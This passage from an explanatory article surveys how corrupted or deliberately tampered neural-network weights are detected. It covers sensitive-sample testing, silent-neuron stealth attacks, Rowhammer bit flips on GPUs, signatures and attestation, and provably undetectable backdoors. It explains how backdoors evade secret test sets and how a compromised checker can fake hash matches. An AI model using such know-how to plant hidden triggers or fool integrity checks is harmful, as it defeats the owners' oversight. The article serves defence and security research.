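max_x min_f ‖p(x) − p_f(x)‖²

where p(x) is the healthy network's list of class probabilities and p_f(x) is the list from the network with fault pattern f. The program looks at the fault pattern that changes the probabilities least and adjusts the input to make that change as large as possible. It then crosses off every pattern for which the input changes the label, and searches for another input for the rest.

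On three small image classifiers, 2 to 31 inputs were enough to detect every fault pattern in lists of 50 to 200. The same inputs detected 97.8% to 99.9% of 1,000 new patterns. Generating the inputs took about 80 seconds to more than two hours.

These faults were very severe. Each pattern altered 5% or 10% of the weights and flipped at least half of the bits in each altered weight. In FP32, this flips the top exponent bit in at least half of the altered weights on average, which makes many weights enormous. Ordinary pictures might also have revealed many of these patterns, but the paper does not test that.

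In principle, the same search could target single bit flips, but the list of targets would be very long because a network with 100,000 FP32 weights has 3.2 million possible flips. Moussa and colleagues consider faults that cause no misclassification safe to ignore. That makes sense for a fault that never changes a label, but a fault that changes none of the test labels may still change the label of another picture.

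### Sensitive samples

Another way to create test inputs is to measure how strongly the output depends on each weight. He, Zhang and Lee (2018), in *VerIDeep*, developed this method for people who run a network on someone else's computers and cannot read its weights there. For weight w_kj, which multiplies activation x_k and contributes to the sum y_j, the sensitivity of an output f is

∂f/∂w_kj = x_k × ∂f/∂y_j

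A test input exposes a faulty weight only if the fault changes the neuron's weighted sum and that change reaches the output. The gradient of the output with respect to the weight combines these two conditions. It is the product of the activation that the weight multiplies and the gradient of the output with respect to the sum. The first factor is zero if the weight multiplies a zero activation, and the second is zero if a small change in the sum does not reach the output.

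The program starts with an ordinary picture and changes its pixels step by step to increase the sum of the squared sensitivities. It keeps the pixels within their normal range and the picture close to the original. The owner runs the finished pictures, called sensitive samples, on a trusted copy of the network and records the outputs.

The formula is exact only for very small changes. A bit flip can be large enough to have an effect even where the sensitivity is zero. If a neuron's sum is −20, ReLU outputs 0 and a tiny change makes no difference, but an error that adds 64 to the sum raises the output to 44. However, if the activation multiplied by the faulty weight is zero, no finite error in that weight changes the sum.

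One sample can have a high total sensitivity because a few weights affect the output strongly, even if many others have no effect. He and colleagues therefore generate 100 samples and choose a few that together activate as many neurons as possible. Finding the best combination is computationally hard, so the program starts with the sample that activates the most neurons, then repeatedly adds the one that activates the most new neurons. In a face recogniser, ten samples activated 3,296 of the 4,096 neurons in a layer, or 80.5%. The other 800 stayed at or near zero in all ten, so errors in the weights that multiply their outputs would be hard or impossible to detect.

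The table shows how often the samples detected changes to three networks when the tester could see only the top label.

| Change to the network | 1 sample | 2 samples | 5 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face recogniser, partly retrained by an attacker | 94.1% | 99.8% | 100% |
| Traffic-sign reader, retrained to misread stop signs | 87.68% | 99.97% | 100% |
| Image classifier, converted from 32 to 8 bits | 50.29% | 84.68% | 99.14% |

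For the traffic-sign reader, testing with two ordinary pictures revealed the change only 10.6% of the time. The 2019 published version, *Sensitive-Sample Fingerprinting of Deep Neural Networks*, reports detection rates above 99.95% for all the attacks tested.

All of these changes affected many weights. In another test, He and colleagues added random noise to 1% of the weights in a single-layer network and detected the change more than 95% of the time, but they did not test a single bit flip. They calculated sensitivities only for the last layer, because every attack they knew of changes that layer. An accidental fault can be in any layer, so a test for such faults should include the sensitivities of every layer.

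He and colleagues report no false alarms, since the same network produces the same output for the same picture. False alarms may occur, however, if the recorded outputs come from a different kind of processor, which rounds sums differently. An input designed to react to tiny changes in the weights could also react to tiny differences in rounding.

Ahmed and Tahoori object that test inputs force a device to interrupt its normal work, which can be impractical for a system that must always be on. They add that some methods store as many as 10,000 inputs, and that testing at intervals misses most brief errors during a calculation. This last objection matters less for wrong stored weights, which are still there at the next test. The interruption can also be short. At 30 pictures per second, running ten test pictures once a minute takes about 0.6% of the device's time.

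### Faults that no input can reveal

Some wrong weights never change the network's outputs, so no test input can reveal them through those outputs. Examples include a finite error in a weight that multiplies a dead neuron's output and any error in an expert that the router can never select. Testing the layer or expert directly would find both.

Bounds on a neuron's inputs can sometimes prove that it is dead. If each input x_i lies between 0 and 1, the largest sum the neuron can produce is its bias plus all its positive weights. A neuron with weights 1 and −2 and a bias of −1.5 can reach at most −0.5, so ReLU always outputs 0. Deeper in the network, this calculation is often inconclusive because it assumes that all activations can take their most extreme values together.

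In *Fault-Criticality Assessment for AI Accelerators using Graph Convolutional Networks*, Chaudhuri, Talukdar and colleagues studied stuck bits in a 128 × 128 grid of multipliers used to recognize handwritten digits. They note that many faults in such hardware tend to be harmless in practice, though the same fault may matter when the chip runs another network.

A hidden wrong weight can also start to matter when developers modify the network, and the clearest danger is quantization. Suppose a weight of 0.5 multiplies a dead neuron's output, and a flip in the weight's top exponent bit turns it into 1.7 × 10^38. The network still gives the right answers, because the product is zero. If developers then convert the layer to INT8, the 255 steps must cover a range that includes this weight, so each step will be about 7 × 10^35 and every other weight in the layer will round to zero.

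A smaller error does less damage. If a flipped exponent bit turns a hidden weight of 0.1 into 1.6 in a layer whose other weights lie between −1 and 1, the quantization steps become 30% larger and every weight in the layer loses some precision.

Pruning, which removes weights to make a network smaller, can either delete the fault or preserve it. Removing the dead neuron also removes the faulty weight. But a common method deletes the weights closest to zero, so it will keep a weight that has grown from 3 to 67 and may delete a correct one instead.

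Fine-tuning (further training on new data) usually won't correct a wrong weight while it remains hidden. Each correction is proportional to the activation that the weight multiplies, so the weight isn't corrected while a dead neuron keeps that activation at zero. However, fine-tuning also changes the earlier layers, which can make the neuron active again. The wrong weight then starts to affect the output and training can correct it, but a very large weight may disrupt the training first.

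The old test answers no longer apply after any of these modifications. He and colleagues point out that their method cannot distinguish an intended update from tampering, so the owner has to generate new samples each time. If the network were already faulty, the owner would record its wrong answers as correct, so the safest time to compare the weights with their original signature is just before a modification.

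## What if someone hides the change on purpose?

An accidental fault escapes notice by luck, because a particle is as likely to hit a weight that affects every input as one that multiplies zero almost all the time. Someone who changes a network deliberately can choose the weight, the size of the change, and the inputs that expose it. They can make the chance p that an ordinary input exposes the change practically zero, then supply the one input that does whenever they like. Even millions of matching outputs are therefore weak evidence that nobody has deliberately changed the network.

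A change that does nothing until the attacker activates it is harder to detect than one that does immediate damage. Galil and colleagues chose their two sign flips to do as much damage as possible, and a handful of test questions would have revealed them.

### A neuron that stays silent

*The feasibility and inevitability of stealth attacks* (Tyukin, Higham and colleagues, 2023) considers an attacker who can edit a network, such as a disgruntled member of the team that built it. The attacker wants the network to give a chosen answer to one input, called the trigger. The owner keeps a secret set of M test inputs with recorded outputs, and reruns them to check for tampering. The attack succeeds if the output changes by at most ε on every test input and by at least Δ on the trigger.

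The paper splits the network into two parts. The first turns an input into a list of n numbers, its features z, and the second turns the features into an answer. The attacker adds one neuron to an output of the second part:

D × ReLU(w·z − b)

where w·z is a weighted sum of the features, b is a threshold, and D sets the strength of the effect. While w·z is below b, the neuron outputs zero and D multiplies that zero. This is how an accidental fault stays hidden too, but now someone has arranged it. If the neuron is silent on all M test inputs, ε is exactly zero and the outputs match to the last bit.

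One neuron is enough because of the geometry of high-dimensional space. An input's features can be treated as a point in n-dimensional space. The neuron switches on only beyond a flat boundary, which the attacker places just short of the trigger, in a random direction from the centre. In two or three dimensions, quite a few test points might lie beyond the boundary, but in 200 dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to any given point, so a test point typically extends only about 7% of its distance from the centre that way. If the boundary is 30% as far from the centre as the farthest test point, even that point would have to extend more than four times as far as usual in the chosen direction to switch the neuron on.

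Suppose that all the test points lie within a distance R of the centre, and that the attacker can find an input with exactly the features they want. The probability of success is then at least

1 − M × Γ(n/2) / (2√π Γ((n+1)/2)) × (1 − c²)^((n−1)/2) / c

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions, and c is slightly less than the distance to the boundary divided by R. The table uses c = 0.3.

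| Features | Secret test inputs | Guaranteed chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2,500 | 98% |
| 200 | 25,000 | 80% |
| 200 | 250,000 | none |
| 400 | 1,000,000 | over 99.9% |

Extra features help the attacker exponentially, while a larger test set helps the owner only in proportion to its size. The attacker can also place the trigger farther out. With 200 features and 250,000 test inputs, raising c from 0.3 to 0.5 cuts the attacker's chance of failure to at most about five in a billion.

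The attacker needs access to the network, a value for R, and a rough idea of M. They do not need to know the test inputs, so keeping them secret does not protect the owner. The theorem covers any fixed set of inputs whose features lie within R, including sensitive samples if the attacker picks the direction independently of them.

The hardest assumption to meet is that the attacker can find an input with nearly the right features. For 200 features and 2,500 test inputs, the guarantee is 95.6% if the features miss their target by up to 1% and 10.5% if they miss by up to 5%. At 10%, there is no guarantee. A second theorem by Tyukin and colleagues still guarantees 88.6% at 10%, but it assumes that the test inputs' features are random and well spread out. Real features can be far from that, as in one network the researchers tested, where fewer than 9 of the 128 features were nonzero on average.

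The theorems also cover only attacks that add a neuron, which changes the size of the network and might reveal the attack. Replacing an existing neuron keeps the size the same, but the evidence that this works comes from experiments on small networks. With handwritten digits, the attack succeeded in all 20 attempts when the researchers added a neuron and in 17 of 20 when they replaced one. With small colour pictures, adding a neuron succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts, and in the other seven the neuron responded to some of the 1,000 test pictures.

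Replacement works because large networks contain neurons they hardly use. In one layer of the colour-picture network, 85 of the 128 neurons could each be removed on their own without changing any answer on the test set. An owner who picks test inputs to activate as many neurons as possible might notice that the old neuron is gone, even if the new one stays inactive. Pruning unused neurons before release would leave the attacker fewer places to hide a change.

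A hash of the weights detects both versions of the attack without needing the trigger. Tyukin and colleagues recommend computing these hashes while the network runs, to detect changes made after the owner downloaded the network from a trusted source.

### Changing weights in a graphics card's memory

An attacker may be able to change weights in memory without editing the model file. Rowhammer is a weakness of DRAM in which rapid, repeated access to rows of memory cells makes neighbouring cells leak charge until their bits flip. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first paper to demonstrate it on a discrete graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 with GDDR6 memory. The attacker had only ordinary user rights but took turns with the victim using the card, and error correction was off.

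The researchers found eight bits they could flip in the four memory banks they tested. They used four of those bits to attack five image classifiers with FP16 weights. The classifiers averaged 71.26% accuracy on ImageNet before the attack.

| Bit of the weight | Average accuracy after one flip |
|---|---|
| Top exponent bit, first location | 0.08% |
| Top exponent bit, second location | 0.09% |
| Mantissa bit, first location | 71.24% |
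| Mantissa bit, second location | 71.24% |

Each result is the worst of 50 attempts, with the same faulty memory cell holding a different weight each time. But one of the top exponent flips usually destroyed almost all the accuracy within eight attempts.

An accuracy of 0.1% is no better than guessing among 1,000 classes, so comparing the network with a healthy copy would reveal this attack almost immediately. The mantissa flips were much better hidden. One of them left the accuracy of three of the five networks unchanged to two decimal places, although the weight in memory was wrong.

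Rowhammer gives an attacker much less control than editing a file, because which cells flip depends on the memory chip. In the FP32 versions of the networks, none of the available flips hit the top exponent bit. The experiment does not show that Rowhammer could plant a silent neuron, which would require setting many weights to chosen values.

NVIDIA responded by urging customers to turn on error correction (The Hacker News, 2025). On the A6000, this used about 6.5% of the memory and slowed machine-learning programs by 3% to 10%. Error correction fixes single-bit flips, which was enough to stop the 2025 attack.

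A year later, Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026) reported a stronger attack in *GPUThor*. It produced between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards with error correction off, compared with 758 for the best earlier attack. With so many flips, some fall close together. The researchers found 387 double flips and two triple flips, which the card's error-correcting code can't repair.

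With error correction on, the A6000 had about one uncorrectable error an hour, and each one made the card unusable until someone reset it. The card takes about 10 milliseconds to stop a program after detecting such an error, and the program can use the corrupted data in the meantime. The researchers used these errors to crash the card and to take control of the host computer. This threatens the weights indirectly, because someone who controls the host can rewrite them. According to The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer*, NVIDIA issued a security notice on 21 August 2026.

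Both attacks worked only on certain hardware. The 2025 study found no flips on a laptop RTX 3080 or on an A100, a server card with HBM memory. The 2026 attack failed on the HBM, GDDR6X and newer GDDR6 cards tested. Tom's Hardware reports that other Rowhammer attacks worked on most of the 25 GDDR6 cards tested but failed on cards with GDDR6X or GDDR7. These failures do not prove that the other memories are safe, because built-in error correction can hide single flips and a better attack may succeed.

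The attack on weights also depends on how a cloud provider shares its cards, because the attacker's data and the victim's data must be in the same memory bank. NVIDIA's confidential computing mode prevents this by giving each card to a single customer, and another mode divides the memory so that customers never share a bank.

### A signature that an attacker cannot match

Random faults rarely cancel in a plain checksum, but an attacker can choose changes that do. A cyclic redundancy check has the same weakness, because anyone who knows the dividing pattern can work out which sets of bit flips leave no remainder.

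A cryptographic hash solves this problem, but it involves no secret, so anyone can compute the correct hash of the altered weights. If the reference hash is stored beside the weights, the attacker can replace both and the check will pass, so the reference hash has to be stored somewhere the attacker cannot write.

Another option is a message authentication code, which is computed from the data and a secret key. An attacker without the key cannot compute a valid code for altered weights, so the reference code can be stored in ordinary memory, but the key must be protected. The attacker can still restore an old version of the weights along with its valid code. To prevent that, the code should also cover a version number, and the checker should know which version to expect.

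A key can also stop an attacker from targeting the weak points of an error-correcting code. In SANAI, Rahaman and colleagues use a secret key to decide which weights share a block of the code. Without this mixing, flipping 500 selected bits left between 9 and 49 blocks with more errors than the code could correct. With it, five of the six settings tested had no such blocks. In one test, 500 selected flips cut an image classifier's accuracy to 10.1%, and the code restored it to 94.9%. Rahaman and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know the key and that the layers holding the check bits stay intact.

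None of this helps if the attacker controls the checker. Someone who has taken over the host computer, as in the 2026 Rowhammer attack, can replace the checking program with one that always reports a match. The checker therefore belongs on separate hardware or another machine. A remote checker can send a random number and request a hash of that number together with the weights, so the device cannot reuse an old answer. Even then, compromised software could run the altered weights and keep a clean copy for computing the hash.

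The checker also has to read the weights in memory, because Rowhammer leaves the file on disk intact. It has to run repeatedly, preferably at unpredictable times, so that an attacker cannot make a change just after one check and reverse it just before the next.

### Signed files and hardware attestation

A publisher can protect a model's files with a digital signature. The publisher hashes the files and signs the list of hashes with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the list came from the publisher and that the files match it. An attacker who alters a file cannot sign the new hashes with the public key, because signing requires the private key.

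A valid signature shows that the files have not changed since the holder of the private key signed them. It does not show that the model was sound when it was signed, and it offers no protection if someone has stolen the key. It also does not cover changes after loading, including conversion to another number format and changes in memory.

Hardware attestation checks the computer that runs the model. A chip with a built-in private key measures the software as the machine starts, usually by hashing it, and signs a report of the results. A remote user checks the signature and compares the hashes with those of software they trust. The report also includes a random number sent by the user, which shows that the report is new.

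This makes it much harder to swap in a dishonest checker. But a report that lists only the firmware and the operating system does not cover the weights. To cover them, the measured software must hash the weights as it loads them and add the result to the report. The report covers only the moment of measurement, so a bit that flips an hour later will not appear in it. It also does not rule out flaws in the approved software that let an attacker in afterwards.

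The two methods work best together. Attestation can show that a trusted loading program is running, and that program can verify the publisher's signature before it loads the weights. The program can then record a hash of the loaded weights and keep checking them against that hash.

### When the change comes before the reference

All these methods need a signature recorded while the weights were still correct, and that record may not exist. Developers often pay another company to fine-tune a published network on private data. Fine-tuning is supposed to change the weights, so nobody has a hash of what they should become.

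*WIP*, a working draft by Khan, Smith and Kulkarni (2026), studies an attack that fits this gap. Weight Surgery, which Zehavi and Shamir introduced in 2023, targets face recognition. The network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, and the system decides that two photographs show the same person if their lists are close enough. An attacker who alters only the last linear layer can "merge" two people, so that the system mistakes one for the other, or "shatter" one person, so that the system no longer recognises them.

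Ordinary accuracy tests are unlikely to reveal the attack if it targets only a few people. When Khan and colleagues merged 40 pairs of people, accuracy on everyone else fell from 99.8% to 89.8%, but smaller attacks left it almost unchanged. The attack also looks like fine-tuning, which often changes the same layer, and an attacker can time it to coincide with an official update.

The proposed defence needs no clean copy of the network. It relies on the earlier layers, which the attack leaves alone. For a pair of photographs, it measures the distance between them twice, once at the last nonlinear layer and once at the final layer. At each layer it computes

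score = p_different / (p_same + p_different)

where p_different and p_same measure how typical that distance is of two different people and of one person. The researchers estimated these from 64 pairs of each kind. If the two scores differ by more than a set limit, the system raises an alarm.

Suppose an attacker has made the network treat two people as one. If the distance at the earlier layer is 99 times more typical of different people than of one person, the score there is 0.99. If the distance at the altered layer is 99 times more typical of one person, the score there is 0.01. The gap of 0.98 reveals the attack.

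The tests used 1,000 networks with one merged pair each and another 1,000 with four shattered people each. With the limit set to give one false alarm per 1,000 honest comparisons, the method caught 95.6% of the comparisons affected by merging and 92.0% of those affected by shattering. At one false alarm per 10,000, it caught 92.5% of the comparisons affected by merging.

False alarms matter because attacks are rare. If 10 of 100,000 comparisons at an airport involve merged people, the first setting catches nine or ten of them and raises about 100 false alarms. The second catches about nine and raises about ten false alarms. The method works less well on people who look alike, since the earlier layer may also confuse them, and it fails if the attacker changes that layer too.

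The alarm also depends on the inputs, since it can go off only when the system compares photographs of the affected people. A merged pair therefore stays hidden until one of them arrives at the gate. A correct signature could have revealed the change beforehand, if one had existed.

For some networks, there may be no practical way to find the change. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved two such results in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022). A backdoor is a hidden change that lets whoever made it control the network's answers, as the silent neuron does.

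The first result applies to any classifier, provided the tester can only submit inputs and read the answers. The altered network checks each input for a hidden digital signature and gives the attacker's answer if the signature is valid. To find an input on which the altered and original networks differ, a tester would have to forge a signature. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as much of internet security already does. Someone who reads the weights might still notice the added signature check.

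The second result holds even if the tester has all the weights and the training data. It covers simpler networks, in which many weights are drawn at random at the start of training and never changed. A dishonest trainer follows the normal procedure but draws those weights from a slightly different distribution, which creates the backdoor. If certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can distinguish the resulting network from an honestly trained one. The proof does not extend to deep networks trained in the usual way.

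In this second case, inspecting the finished weights won't reveal the backdoor, but inspecting the training could. The trainer plants the backdoor through the random numbers used in training. If the customer supplies those numbers and the trainer uses others, the customer can repeat the training and get weights that differ from the trainer's. This requires training that produces exactly the same bits each time and enough computing power to train the network twice.
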